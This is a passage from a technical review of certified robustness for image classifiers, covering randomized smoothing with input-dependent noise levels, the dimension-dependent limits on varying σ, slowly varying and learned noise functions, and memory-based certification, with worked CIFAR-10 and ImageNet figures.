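4. Evaluate the probability of class B at x₁. Súkeník and colleagues call this function ξ:

ξ_>(a) = F(λ₁, (σ₀²/σ₁²) · Q(λ₀, 1 − p_A)).

For σ₁ > σ₀ the ball belongs to class A, so the formula becomes

ξ_<(a) = 1 − F(λ₁, (σ₀²/σ₁²) · Q(λ₀, p_A)).

The certificate at x₀ can cover x₁ if ξ is below 0.5, because class A then keeps its majority at x₁ for every base classifier that is consistent with the measured p_A. If ξ is above 0.5, class A loses its majority there for at least one such classifier, so the certificate cannot cover x₁.

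In the CIFAR-10 example, λ₀ is 421, λ₁ is 380 and ξ is about 0.985. If σ were 0.5 at both points, class B would reach only 0.37 at the same distance, and the certificate would comfortably cover x₁. For the certificate to cover x₁ when the two levels differ, they must be much closer than 5%. With σ₁ = 0.4925, 1.5% below σ₀, ξ is 0.498 and x₁ only just passes.

The formulas hide how distance and noise trade off against each other, but a simple approximation brings it out. The logarithm of q₁/q₀ is a sum over N coordinates, so for large N and noise levels within a few per cent of each other it is nearly normal. The condition ξ < 0.5 then reduces to roughly

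(a/σ₀)² + 2N(σ₁/σ₀ − 1)² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)².

The right-hand side limits the sum of the two terms on the left. Without the second term, the inequality is the standard condition a < σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A). The second term is the squared change in noise, measured in the standard errors 1/√(2N) from above. For p_A = 0.99 the limit is 5.41. At σ₀ = 0.5, a distance of 1.0 makes the first term 4, which leaves 1.41 for the second. The noise can therefore change by at most √(1.41/6,144), or 1.5%, which agrees with the exact test. At distance 0.5 the permitted change is 2.7%. On ImageNet, a 1% change makes the second term 39, while the largest limit that 100,000 samples can establish is about 14.5.

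### The limit at distance zero

ξ never decreases as a grows, so if a pair of noise levels fails the test at distance zero it fails at every distance. Theorem 2.4 turns this into an explicit bound on the ratio of the two levels. The proof for σ₁ < σ₀ is short.

At a = 0 both non-centralities vanish, and ξ_>(0) is the ordinary chi-squared probability of (σ₀²/σ₁²)·Q(0, 1 − p_A). The median of a chi-squared variable lies below its mean N, so ξ_>(0) exceeds 0.5 whenever Q(0, 1 − p_A) is at least N·σ₁²/σ₀². Write y for σ₁²/σ₀². A Chernoff bound, which is a standard estimate for the tails of a sum, limits the probability that a chi-squared variable falls below yN to (y·e^(1−y))^(N/2). If this is less than 1 − p_A, the quantile must lie above yN, and the certificate fails. Taking logarithms, no certificate at x₀ can cover x₁ if

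log(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 log(1 − p_A)/N.

For σ₁ > σ₀, the same condition holds with σ₁²/σ₀² multiplied by (N − 1)/N. This factor comes from a lower bound on the median.

Corollary 2.5 is weaker but easier to use. Since log(1 − u) + u is less than −u²/2 for u between 0 and 1, setting u = 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² shows that the certificate fails whenever

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−log(1 − p_A)/N)).

With p_A = 0.99, −log(0.01) is 4.605. On CIFAR-10, dividing by N = 3,072 and taking the square root gives 0.0387, so the minimum ratio between the two noise levels is √(1 − 0.0774), or about 0.961. On ImageNet, the root is 0.00484 and the minimum ratio is about 0.995. The bound depends on the dimension only through √N, so an image with four times as many pixels permits about half the relative difference.

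Súkeník and colleagues give these minimum ratios σ₁/σ₀ from Theorem 2.4:

| | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (N = 784) | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 (N = 3,072) | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet (N = 196,608) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

The last column uses the highest p_A that 100,000 samples can certify at the usual error level. Even at that p_A, the noise level can fall by only 0.7% on ImageNet.

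These ratio limits are necessary but far from sufficient. If a pair of inputs is exactly at the limit, the certificate fails for any nonzero distance between them. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, which has a radius of about 1.5 at a constant σ of 0.5. If σ varies, a radius of 1.0 requires every point within that distance to have a noise level of at least 0.953σ₀, and in practice the levels have to be much closer.

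The thresholds are also slightly loose at distance zero, although Súkeník and colleagues describe them as very tight. Solving ξ_>(0) = 0.5 directly gives 0.984, 0.970, 0.961 and 0.952 for the CIFAR-10 row, so the permitted fall at p_A = 0.9 is 1.6% instead of 2.7%. The table is sufficient for showing that a published certificate fails, but someone designing a noise function should use ξ.

The limit on increases in σ is nearly the same as the limit on decreases. For CIFAR-10 and p_A = 0.99, Theorem 2.4 rules out any σ₁ more than 3.9% above σ₀, and the exact test lowers this limit to 3.0%.

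The search in *Insta-RS* can exceed these small limits. Súkeník and colleagues point out that if it changes σ² by the base value at each step, its two closest levels have a ratio of √15/4, or 0.968. This ratio is too low for every ImageNet entry in the table, and it also fails the exact test on CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.99. The method draws its step sizes at random, so smaller steps also occur, but two runs on the same image can then choose different values of σ. On ImageNet, those values would have to agree to within half a per cent before a certificate at p_A = 0.99 could cover even the image itself.

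### Other proofs of the same limit

A different theorem, in an appendix to *SmoothMix* (2021), a paper about training base classifiers, shows that replacing Gaussian noise with another common kind would not allow σ to vary freely. It covers any noise with independent, identically distributed coordinates and a finite fourth moment. The theorem uses a base classifier that returns class A only on a thin shell around x₀, at the distance where noise of level σ₀ usually lands. Noise of a different level σ₁ usually misses the shell. The worst-case probability of class A is then at most C/N, however close the two inputs are, where C depends on p_A, the two noise levels and the shape of the noise. Because the theorem fixes two unequal levels and lets N grow, it gives no threshold for a particular data set.

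The true limit is no stricter than the order of 1/√N. This follows from a theorem that Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) proved in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same region. For noise added to a single input, it is the most that any class probability can change when σ₀ becomes σ₁. By the theorem, it is at most 1.5·√N·|σ₁²/σ₀² − 1|. A class with probability 0.99 has to drop by 0.49 to lose its majority. On CIFAR-10 this requires σ to change by at least 0.29%, so smaller changes can never alter the prediction at x₀ itself. This figure is lower than the exact 3% because Devroye and colleagues did not try to optimize their constants, but both figures shrink as 1/√N.

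Súkeník and colleagues also tried a proof that does not involve the worst-case ball. Before the tight theorem for constant noise, Li and colleagues had obtained a weaker one from the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, with an adjustable order α. The extension to two noise levels relies on two facts. Passing noisy inputs through f cannot increase the divergence. And if the divergence between the label probabilities at x₀ and at x₁ is small enough, with a limit that depends only on p_A, p_B and α, both inputs have the same winning class. What remains is the divergence between the two Gaussians, which is

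αa²/(2s²) + (N/(1 − α)) · log(s/(σ₁^(1−α) σ₀^α)), where s² = (1 − α)σ₁² + ασ₀².

The first term grows with distance and does not involve N. The second does not involve distance. It adds the same positive amount for every coordinate whenever σ₀ and σ₁ differ, so in high dimensions it exceeds the limit even at a = 0. Súkeník and colleagues illustrate this with p_A = 0.99, σ₀ = 1 and σ₁ = 0.8. For these values the formula gives no radius at all beyond 47 dimensions, while the ball test still permits a positive radius at 63. The Rényi version is therefore weaker, as it was for constant noise, and it also assumes a single level σ₁ everywhere except at x₀. (The last inequality in the printed proof points the wrong way, but the radius formula is correct.)

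### Varying the noise never enlarges the radius for a given σ₀ and p_A

Theorem B.6 compares whole certificates rather than pairs of noise levels. For given σ₀ and p_A at x₀, constant noise gives the radius R_C = σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A), and no noise function permits a larger radius.

The proof uses the half-space from the constant-noise argument, which is consistent with the measured p_A. If x₁ is farther from x₀ than R_C, it lies on the side of class B. A Gaussian centred inside a half-space has more than half its probability there, whatever its standard deviation. Class B therefore wins at x₁ for every σ₁, so no certificate can include x₁.

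Varying the noise can help only by providing a better σ₀. Where f stays accurate under heavy noise, raising σ₀ from 0.25 to 1.0 can make the constant-noise radius four times as large, which would still be worthwhile if changes in σ nearby removed part of that gain. But the per-input searches let σ vary inside the ball and still report the theoretical maximum, R_C, without reducing it to account for the variation.

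### From pairs of inputs to a whole data set

A limit of 1.5% over a distance of 1.0 still allows σ to vary by more than 1.5% across CIFAR-10, because small changes can accumulate between images that are far apart. The relevant quantity is the semi-elasticity r, the largest rate at which log σ(x) may change per unit of distance.

If σ may fall by 1.5% over each unit of distance, as in the example above, two images 20 apart can have noise levels that differ by a factor of about 1.36. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no two CIFAR-10 images are more than √3,072 ≈ 55 apart, so at this rate σ can never differ by more than a factor of 2.3. The range that would suit the images in the earlier example, from 0.25 to 1.0, requires a factor of 4.

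Súkeník and colleagues then sketch an argument about what happens to this range when the same kind of picture has a higher resolution.

1. Let the desired certified radius be c√N. At that distance from x₀, σ may have fallen to σ₀·exp(−rc√N).
2. By Corollary 2.5, this ratio has to be at least √(1 − 2√(−log p_B/N)). For large N that requires r to be at most √(−log p_B)/(cN).
3. Let two typical test images be C√N apart. Over that distance σ can change by a relative amount of about rC√N, which is at most (C/c)·√(−log p_B)/√N.

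The permitted relative spread of σ across the data set therefore falls as 1/√N. (The printed version has C under the square root, which does not affect the trend.) An ImageNet picture at 256 × 256 has 64 times as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the spread would be eight times smaller. If σ could differ by a factor of 1.36 between two CIFAR-10 images, it could differ by a factor of only about 1.04 between two ImageNet images.

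How seriously to take this depends on the assumptions. It is plausible that distances grow as √N, since enlarging a picture by repeating its pixels has exactly that effect. Súkeník and colleagues also assume that the distance to the decision boundary grows at the same rate, because a line between two images should cross the boundary about equally often at any resolution. Under these assumptions, σ and the desired radius should grow as √N too. Cohen and colleagues support part of this argument by noting that higher-resolution pictures tolerate more noise per pixel before their content disappears.

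Published evaluations do not follow the last assumption. Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet with the same noise levels as CIFAR-10, so the ceilings on the radius were also the same. If the desired radius stays fixed while N grows, step 2 requires r to fall only as 1/√N. The growing distance between images offsets this, so the permitted spread across the data set stays roughly constant. The 1/√N trend in the spread therefore applies when the desired radius grows with the size of the picture. For the radii that people usually report, the permitted spread is no worse on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although the noise function has to be far smoother from one point to the next.

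### What the limit leaves open

Anderson and colleagues summarize these results by writing that input-dependent smoothing suffers, in general, from the curse of dimensionality. That is a fair summary for certificates that use only p_A and no other information about f. But a trained network need not resemble the worst-case classifier, which labels noisy images mainly by their distance from a faraway point, regardless of what they depict.

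More information about f can rule out the strange classifier. Suppose σ(x) can take only the values 0.5 and 0.475. One could certify x₀ twice, once at each level, and divide the permitted error α between the two runs. If both runs return the same class, the ordinary theorem applies to each level separately, and the prediction holds at every point within the smaller of the two radii, whichever level that point receives. This works even though the levels differ by 5%, which is more than a certificate based on a single p_A allows on CIFAR-10. The length-based classifier from the beginning of this section would fail the second run, because class B wins there. This method requires a full batch of samples for every possible level.

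Estimating the runner-up's probability separately relaxes the threshold a little but does not change the dependence on N. The derivation uses p_A only through p_B = 1 − p_A, and Súkeník and colleagues note that it works equally well with a smaller measured p_B. Lowering p_B from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the CIFAR-10 ratio from 0.973 to 0.961.

They add that their certification method can also use a measured p_B, but with three or more classes it is not enough to keep p_B below 0.5, because a runner-up can win with less than half of the vote. For constant noise with p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.05, requiring only that p_B stay below 0.5 would give a radius of 1.64σ, while the tight formula of Cohen and colleagues gives only 0.95σ. A sound version of the method has to show that class A stays ahead of the runner-up. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A avoids the problem.

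The limit also does not apply where σ is constant throughout the certified ball, however much it varies outside. Sun and colleagues build on this case. They attribute the limit to proofs that use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, and write that a proof based on Lipschitz continuity lets them circumvent it. But their theorem holds because it assumes a constant σ throughout a ball around x₀, and the half-space proof gives the same radius under that assumption. When two noise levels are too far apart, no proof that uses only p_A can guarantee the same prediction at both inputs, because an explicit base classifier matches p_A and makes the smoothed prediction change.

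A noise function that is constant within regions is still subject to the limit at their boundaries. If σ jumps by 5% at some distance from a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.99, points just beyond the jump fail the test, however close they are to the image. The radius certified from p_A alone therefore can't extend past the jump, even if σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) is much larger than the distance to it.

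## Certifying with a noise level that changes slowly

A noise function without jumps has no boundaries where a certificate must stop. If σ(x) changes slowly enough, every point near x₀ gets almost the same noise as x₀, and the ξ test can cover all these points together. Súkeník and colleagues built a complete certification procedure on this idea in 2022, the first for noise functions that are not locally constant. The certificates are sound, but on images the method did no better than constant noise with the same average level.

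### Semi-elasticity

A noise function is semi-elastic with coefficient r if every pair of inputs satisfies

|log σ(x₀) − log σ(x₁)| ≤ r‖x₀ − x₁‖.

This is a Lipschitz condition on log σ. It limits relative change because the ξ test depends on the ratio of the two noise levels. At distance a from x₀, the noise level must lie between σ(x₀)e^(−ra) and σ(x₀)e^(ra). With r = 0.01, it can differ from σ(x₀) by up to about 1% at distance 1 and about 5% at distance 5.

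The condition has to hold across the whole input space, so a designer has to prove it from the formula for σ(x).

### Why two noise levels are enough

Certifying x₀ directly would require running the ξ test against every point around it, each with its own σ. Theorem 3.1 of Súkeník and colleagues reduces this to two tests per distance, one with the lowest σ possible at that distance and one with the highest. If both pass, the test also passes for every σ in between.

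If the test fails at x₁ for some noise level σ₂ below σ₀, it also fails at any smaller level σ₁. Failure at σ₂ means that the worst-case ball of class B contains more than half of the noisy copies of x₁. This ball must contain x₁ itself, because a ball that excludes the centre of a Gaussian fits inside a half-space with less than half of the probability. Reducing the noise from σ₂ to σ₁ moves each noisy copy straight towards x₁. Since the ball is convex, copies that were inside it stay inside, so class B keeps its majority.

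On the upper side, the ball belongs to class A, and the test fails when the ball contains less than half of the copies. If x₁ is inside the ball, more noise moves the copies straight away from x₁, so no copy outside the ball can enter it. If x₁ is outside the ball, class A has less than half of the copies at any noise level. In both cases, a larger σ cannot turn a failure into a pass.

### The certified radius

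Semi-elasticity provides the two extreme levels. Let ξ(R, s) be the value of the test for a point at distance R whose noise level is s. By Theorem 3.2, the certified radius is the largest R for which

ξ_>(R, σ₀e^(−rR)) < 0.5 and ξ_<(R, σ₀e^(rR)) < 0.5.

A larger R makes both tests harder to pass, because the point is farther away and its noise level can differ more. A test that fails at one R therefore fails at every larger R, so the search can stop at the first failure. The certification procedure has four steps.

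1. Compute σ₀ from the noise function.
2. Run the standard procedure at level σ₀ to get the winning class and a lower bound on p_A, or abstain. α needs no correction, because σ₀ does not depend on the samples.
3. Go through a fine grid of distances R, computing both values of ξ at each.
4. Stop at the first R where either value exceeds 0.5, and return the grid point before it.

The published pseudocode returns the distance at which the test failed, so the radius can be too large by up to one grid step. To search faster than a plain loop, Súkeník and colleagues test only grid points 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on until one fails, then search the gap between that point and the previous one tested.

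The tests allow the attacked input to receive its own σ, so the certificate covers the deployed classifier directly.

### What the variation costs

The approximation from the previous section shows how much radius the method gives up. Substituting σ₁ = σ₀e^(±rR) gives, for small rR,

R ≈ σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A) / √(1 + 2Nr²σ₀²).

The numerator is the radius for constant noise. The denominator is the penalty for letting σ vary, and it depends on the number of dimensions N and the product rσ₀.

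With r = 0.01, σ₀ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the noise ratio at distance 1 can fall to e^(−0.01), or 0.990. On CIFAR-10 this is above the necessary limit of 0.961, and the exact test also passes. The certified radius is 1.08, compared with 1.16 for constant noise. On ImageNet the necessary limit is 0.995, so no certificate can reach distance 1, and the approximation gives a radius of only 0.35. To keep the relative loss as small as on CIFAR-10, r would have to be eight times smaller.

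The penalty also keeps R below Φ⁻¹(p_A)/(r√(2N)), however large σ₀ is. With r = 0.01 and 100,000 samples, this limit is about 4.9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNet.

### Numerical problems, and why there are no ImageNet results

The exact test is hard to compute when σ₁ is close to σ₀. The centre of the worst-case ball is then about 1/(2r) from x₀, which is 50 for r = 0.01. The non-centrality parameter of the chi-squared functions is the square of this distance divided by σ₀², or about 10,000 for σ₀ = 0.5 and 174,000 for σ₀ = 0.12. The functions become numerically unstable at values this large.

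Súkeník and colleagues avoid this by keeping the assumed σ₁ from getting too close to σ₀. On CIFAR-10, the lower ratio σ₁/σ₀ in the test is at most 0.9993 + 0.001·log₁₀(p_B), and the upper ratio is at least the reciprocal of that. For p_B = 0.01, the lower threshold is 0.9973. With r = 0.01, this threshold matters only at distances below 0.27, because farther away the noise level may already differ by more than the threshold requires. The certificate stays sound because, by Theorem 3.1, assuming a more extreme noise level can only reduce the radius. But each number of dimensions needs its own thresholds, which are found by plotting ξ and looking for values of σ₁ at which the computation goes wrong.

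This was not enough for ImageNet. A usefully small r there, such as 0.00125, puts the centre of the ball 400 away and makes the non-centrality 64 times larger. Súkeník and colleagues report that the running time of the radius search does not depend on the number of dimensions, so the obstacle is numerical precision rather than speed. The approximate formula above is easy to evaluate at any size, but it cannot serve as a certificate because it is not a proven lower bound on the radius. Súkeník and colleagues leave the problem open, though higher-precision arithmetic or rigorous bounds on the chi-squared tails might solve it.

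### A noise function based on nearest neighbours

The procedure works with any semi-elastic noise function. Súkeník and colleagues use

σ(x) = σ_b · exp(r(D(x) − m)),

where D(x) is the average distance from x to its k nearest training images, σ_b is a base noise level and m is a constant. They set k = 20, with m = 5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on MNIST. These values of m are close to the smallest D(x) in the data, so σ_b is roughly the lowest noise level in use. A much smaller k would make D(x) erratic, and a much larger one would make it nearly the same everywhere.

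The function is meant to give more noise to inputs far from the decision boundary. The argument is that an isolated input is probably far from the boundary, unless the network has overfitted to it. A dense cluster of training images strongly influences the network's weights, so the boundary is more likely to bend around it.

Theorem 4.1 states that this function is semi-elastic with coefficient r. By the triangle inequality, moving x by one unit changes its distance to any fixed image by at most one unit, so its average distance to k fixed images also changes by at most one unit. The nearest images can change as x moves, but D(x) is the minimum of these averages over all sets of k training images, and the minimum of several functions with slope at most 1 also has slope at most 1. Multiplying by r gives the required bound on log σ. The published proof is longer and joins the regions in which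 the set of neighbours stays the same.

The bound is often loose. The slope of D(x) is the length of the average of k unit vectors, each pointing from a neighbour to x, so it equals 1 only if all k neighbours lie in the same direction from x. The certificate still assumes the full rate r at every input.

The system has to store the training set, but the set never changes, so predictions do not depend on earlier queries. The neighbour search has to be exact, because a fast approximate search can return different neighbours for two almost identical inputs, which could make σ jump.

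### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Súkeník and colleagues compared this method with constant noise at σ = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50, setting σ_b to the same value and r to 0.01 or 0.02. With r = 0.01, the average σ(x) was only about 5% above σ_b on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% on MNIST. For σ(x) to reach twice σ_b at this value of r, a CIFAR-10 image would need an average neighbour distance of 74, but no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 55 apart.

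Because the average noise was 5% higher, they added a second comparison with constant noise raised by the same amount. The table shows percentage accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, averaged over eight runs, with standard deviations where they report them.

| σ_b | Varying noise, r = 0.01 | Constant noise at σ_b | Constant noise, 5% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 85.2 ± 0.2 | 85.1 ± 0.6 | 85.3 |
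| 0.25 | 78.0 ± 1.3 | 79.2 ± 0.4 | 78.0 |
| 0.50 | 67.3 ± 0.8 | 67.4 ± 1.8 | 67.3 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Accuracy varies so much between training runs that measuring it to within 0.1 points at σ = 0.50 would take about 400 runs, by the paper's estimate. On MNIST, all the accuracies were between 98.8% and 99.2%.

Varying the noise did not make accuracy more equal across classes either. With varying noise, the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten CIFAR-10 classes was 7.6, 9.9 and 12.0 points at the three base levels, compared with 7.6, 9.7 and 12.2 for constant noise at σ_b.

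Certified accuracy did change. It was higher than with constant noise at σ_b for σ_b = 0.12 and 0.25, but generally lower for 0.50. Súkeník and colleagues explain that certified radii are short when σ is small, so the noise has little distance over which to change. The approximate formula reproduces this pattern. The table below applies it to a CIFAR-10 image with the average σ(x), assuming that p_A stays the same:

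| σ_b | Gain from more noise | Loss from varying noise | Net change in radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 5.1% | 0.5% | +4.6% |
| 0.25 | 5.1% | 2.1% | +3.0% |
| 0.50 | 5.1% | 7.5% | −2.8% |

The gain comes entirely from the higher average noise, which a constant σ can provide without the loss. This agrees with the second comparison, in which the method did not beat constant noise at the same average level, even for σ_b = 0.12. That comparison measured certified accuracy with a single training run per setting, but the calculation is a good reason to believe its result.

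Varying σ still has the advantage that the largest certifiable radius varies too, which makes the drop in certified accuracy known as the waterfall less abrupt. This was the clearest improvement in the experiments. It helps images that get more noise than average but hurts those that get less.

The noise level used in training has to match the one used at test time. When Súkeník and colleagues applied the method to networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained at σ_b, accuracy with r = 0.01 fell by 0.3 to 0.9 points. At σ_b = 0.25, the spread between classes grew from 10.8 to 11.9 points.

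They also trained networks with input-dependent noise, which does not affect soundness. Training with a rate of 0.04, while still certifying with r = 0.01, raised certified accuracy at large radii but lowered plain accuracy. It also narrowed the spread between classes at σ_b = 0.25 from 10.7 to 8.1 points. But this rate raises the average training noise by roughly 22%, and they did not compare it with constant training noise at that level. They did make this comparison for a rate of 0.01, and varying the noise in training brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.

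The extra computation is modest. A CIFAR-10 certificate took 15 to 20 seconds, compared with about 15 for constant noise. Computing σ(x) for the test images added about a minute in total.

### Synthetic data that suit the noise function

The method did better on data designed to suit it. Súkeník and colleagues extended their two-dimensional wedge to a narrow cone in higher dimensions, with the most points near its tip. Points near the tip are then both crowded together and close to the boundary, so neighbour distance is a good guide to how much noise an input can take. A large constant σ also shrinks the cone's region quickly. They tested six versions with 2 to 400 dimensions, capping σ(x) at 5σ_b:

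| Dimensions | r | Constant noise: σ, accuracy | Varying noise: σ_b, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5, 94.3% | 0.4, 96.0% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.5, 94.6% | 0.4, 96.3% |
| 18 | 0.05 | 1.0, 86.0% | 0.8, 88.6% |
| 60 | 0.03 | 1.0, 83.0% | 0.8, 85.0% |
| 180 | 0.01 | 2.0, 71.3% | 1.9, 72.6% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 2.0, 62.3% | 1.95, 62.3% |

They also report larger certified radii. When they set σ_b equal to the constant σ in 2 and 60 dimensions, the radii still grew and accuracy did not change.

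The gaps in accuracy are small. All the figures would fit a test set of 300 points, and for a set of that size the gain in two dimensions is five more points classified correctly. The average σ(x) is not reported for these runs, so part of the increase in radius may again come from using more noise overall. The experiment does support the claim that a noise function matched to the data can help. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that the same function fails on images because Euclidean distance poorly measures how much their content differs, and they propose looking for a better metric. A noise function based on a better metric would still have to satisfy the semi-elasticity condition in Euclidean distance, and the penalty would still grow with N.

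### Learning the noise function

Bergstrom and colleagues replace the neighbour formula with a small neural network that outputs σ(x). They limit the slope of σ itself, not of log σ, and keep σ(x) above a minimum σ_min. Their certificate extends the Lipschitz proof for constant noise. In that proof, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) emphasizes, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is at most 1/σ whatever the base classifier is. With varying noise, the bound becomes

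L = (1/σ_min)(1 + 2·Lip(σ)·K),

where Lip(σ) is the largest slope of the noise network. K depends on N and on a limit p_min that keeps every class probability away from 0 and 1. The certified radius is (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/(2L), with p_A and p_B now standing for the average scores of the top two classes.

K is roughly √(N/2), so the penalty again grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The formula also uses σ_min for every input, so raising σ(x) can enlarge the radius only by widening the gap between the top two classes. Extra noise usually does not widen that gap, which removes the main reason for giving some inputs more noise.

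The published experiment is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Bergstrom and colleagues report that on MNIST their method matches the accuracy of constant noise at σ = 0.25 and 0.5 for small radii, and the robustness of constant noise at σ = 1 for large radii. Their stated settings (σ_min = 0.65, Lip(σ) = 0.5 and p_min = 10⁻⁷) give K ≈ 21 and L ≈ 34, so no certified radius can exceed about 0.15. Constant noise at σ = 1 certifies radii many times larger. Either the settings or the code must differ from the text, so the reported curves are not reliable evidence that a learned noise function helps.

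The slope limit of 0.5 is also very loose. Where σ(x) is near 0.65, it corresponds to a semi-elasticity of about 0.77, while Súkeník and colleagues used 0.01 or 0.02 in their main experiments. A much smaller limit would make the penalty acceptable, but the network could then hardly change σ between neighbouring images.

### Shifting the noise instead of scaling it

Anderson and Sojoudi (2022), in *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, vary the mean of the noise instead of its level. They observe that the radii Súkeník and colleagues certify are not notably larger in practice than those from constant noise. They also prove that zero-mean noise, even if it depends on the input, cannot move a linear decision boundary, so it cannot make a linear classifier more robust.

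Their method handles two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with a base classifier that returns the sign of a score g(x). It finds the training point nearest to x and shifts the score towards that point's label y(x):

new score = g(x) + α·y(x)·‖∇g(x)‖.

Here α is the size of the shift in input space, not the permitted error of a certificate. For a linear g, this is exactly the average score under the shifted noise. For other classifiers, it replaces g with its linear approximation at x. Neither case requires sampling.

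The certificate requires the gradient of g to be Lipschitz with a known constant L, but it requires no Lipschitz condition on the noise. If y stays the same, then over a distance d, g changes by at most (‖∇g(x)‖ + Ld)d and the shift changes by at most αLd. The certified radius is the smaller of two distances. The first is the distance at which these changes could cancel the score at x. The second is the distance within which the label of the nearest training point cannot change, so y and the direction of the shift stay the same.

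Ordinary smoothing treats f as a black box, so having to know L is a much stronger requirement. The nearest-neighbour rule is also a weak guide. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) notes that nearest-neighbour classifiers reach only about 35% accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images. Bai and colleagues replaced the rule with a robust neural network and extended the method to many classes. The resulting classifier mixes the output probabilities of a standard and a robust network, and no longer depends on choosing noise for each input.

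## Certifying with a memory of earlier inputs

A slowly varying σ keeps nearby inputs consistent, but it limits how much the noise can adapt. Two other methods let σ vary freely and keep a record of earlier inputs. They compare each new input with this record and change the new input's noise level or class if the two would otherwise conflict.

### Storing a noise level for each region

*Pretrain-to-Finetune Adversarial Training via Sample-wise Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that stores noise levels. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the method divides the input space into ℓ2 balls called robust regions. As test inputs arrive, it stores these regions and assigns one σ to each. An input that falls inside a stored region uses that region's σ, and its certified ball must stay within the region.

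Any two points in a region get the same noise level, so the standard proof applies to them. The certified radius is the smaller of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and the distance to the edge of the region. An input 0.1 from the edge gets a radius of at most 0.1, however clear the vote is. The input also has to use a noise level chosen for a different image.

Súkeník and colleagues report that the method beat existing ones mainly on CIFAR-10, and that both its training and its testing seem computationally expensive.

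### Storing a class for each ball

In the version of their paper published in 2022, Alfarra and colleagues store classes instead. The system first searches for the σ that gives a new input z its largest radius, then certifies z in the standard way to get a class and a radius R. It then compares z with every stored ball. Let d be the distance from z to the centre of a stored ball and R_i that ball's radius.

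- If the stored ball has the same class as z, nothing changes, even if the two balls overlap.
- If the stored ball has another class and contains z, then z takes the stored class. Its new radius is R_i − d, the distance to the edge of the stored ball, or R if that is smaller.
- If the stored ball has another class and does not contain z, but the two balls overlap, z keeps its class and its radius shrinks to d − R_i.

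Finally, the system adds z to the memory with its adjusted class and radius. (The published code leaves out the limit R in the second case. This is harmless, because the stored ball already fixes the class everywhere within R_i − d of z.)

Three points on a line illustrate the cases. Point 0 arrives first, and its vote gives class A with radius 1, so the system reserves the interval from −1 to 1 for class A. Point 1.5 arrives next, and its vote gives class B with radius 0.8. Its ball would start at 0.7 and overlap the first one, so the system shrinks its radius to 0.5. Point 0.6 arrives last, and its vote gives class B with radius 0.8. But it lies inside the first ball, so the system assigns it class A with radius 0.4.

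If point 0.6 arrives first instead, it keeps class B and reserves the interval from −0.2 to 1.4. Point 0 lies inside that interval, so it must also get class B, with radius 0.2.

| Input | Result of its own vote | Order 0, 1.5, 0.6 | Order 0.6, 0, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, radius 1.0 | A, radius 1.0 | B, radius 0.2 |
| 0.6 | B, radius 0.8 | A, radius 0.4 | B, radius 0.8 |
| 1.5 | B, radius 0.8 | B, radius 0.5 | B, radius 0.8 |

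The network and the noise levels are the same in both orders, yet two of the three points change class.

### What the memory guarantees

A session is the period during which a system keeps one memory. If the system gives an input x a class and a radius R, every other input within R of x that it classifies in the same session gets the same class. The lookup ensures this for later inputs. It also holds for earlier inputs, because the ball around x cannot overlap a stored ball of another class and so cannot contain an input that received another class. The system never shrinks a stored ball.

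In one respect, this guarantee is stronger than an ordinary certificate. It holds with certainty, even if an unlucky sample made R too large, because the lookup involves no sampling. The system has to consult the memory when the vote at a new input is too close to decide, or it might abstain inside a certified ball.

In other respects the guarantee is much weaker. An ordinary certificate describes a fixed function, so it holds on every device that runs the same network with the same σ, even if no one ever submits x. A memory-based certificate holds only for the memory that processed x, so it does not cover a second device, or the same device after someone erases its memory.

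This guarantee doesn't cover most attacks, because an attacker usually alters an image before the system sees it. If the system receives x + δ without having received x, its memory has no ball around x. It then classifies x + δ by a search and vote run on x + δ itself, for which there is no proof. With ordinary smoothing, certified accuracy on a test set estimates the share of new images that no perturbation of a given size can turn into errors. If the system uses a memory, this estimate applies only to attacks in which the clean image comes first.

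The guarantee would suit a service that has to recognize slightly altered copies of images it has already seen, but such a service could compare new images with the stored ones and would not need a certified network.

### The reported gains and their baselines

Alfarra and colleagues tested their method on networks from three training methods: Cohen and colleagues' training on noisy images, Salman and colleagues' adversarial training, and MACER, which rewards large certified radii during training. The networks stayed the same, and only the certification changed. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the best setting for each radius:

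| Data and training method | Radius 0.5, fixed σ | Radius 0.5, searched σ | Radius 1.0, fixed σ | Radius 1.0, searched σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues | 40.1 | 47.8 | 20.2 | 27.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues | 46.7 | 52.1 | 26.5 | 30.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 43.6 | 52.3 | 26.6 | 30.8 |
| ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues | 49.0 | 53.6 | 37.4 | 42.0 |
| ImageNet, Salman and colleagues | 54.6 | 57.4 | 42.2 | 47.0 |

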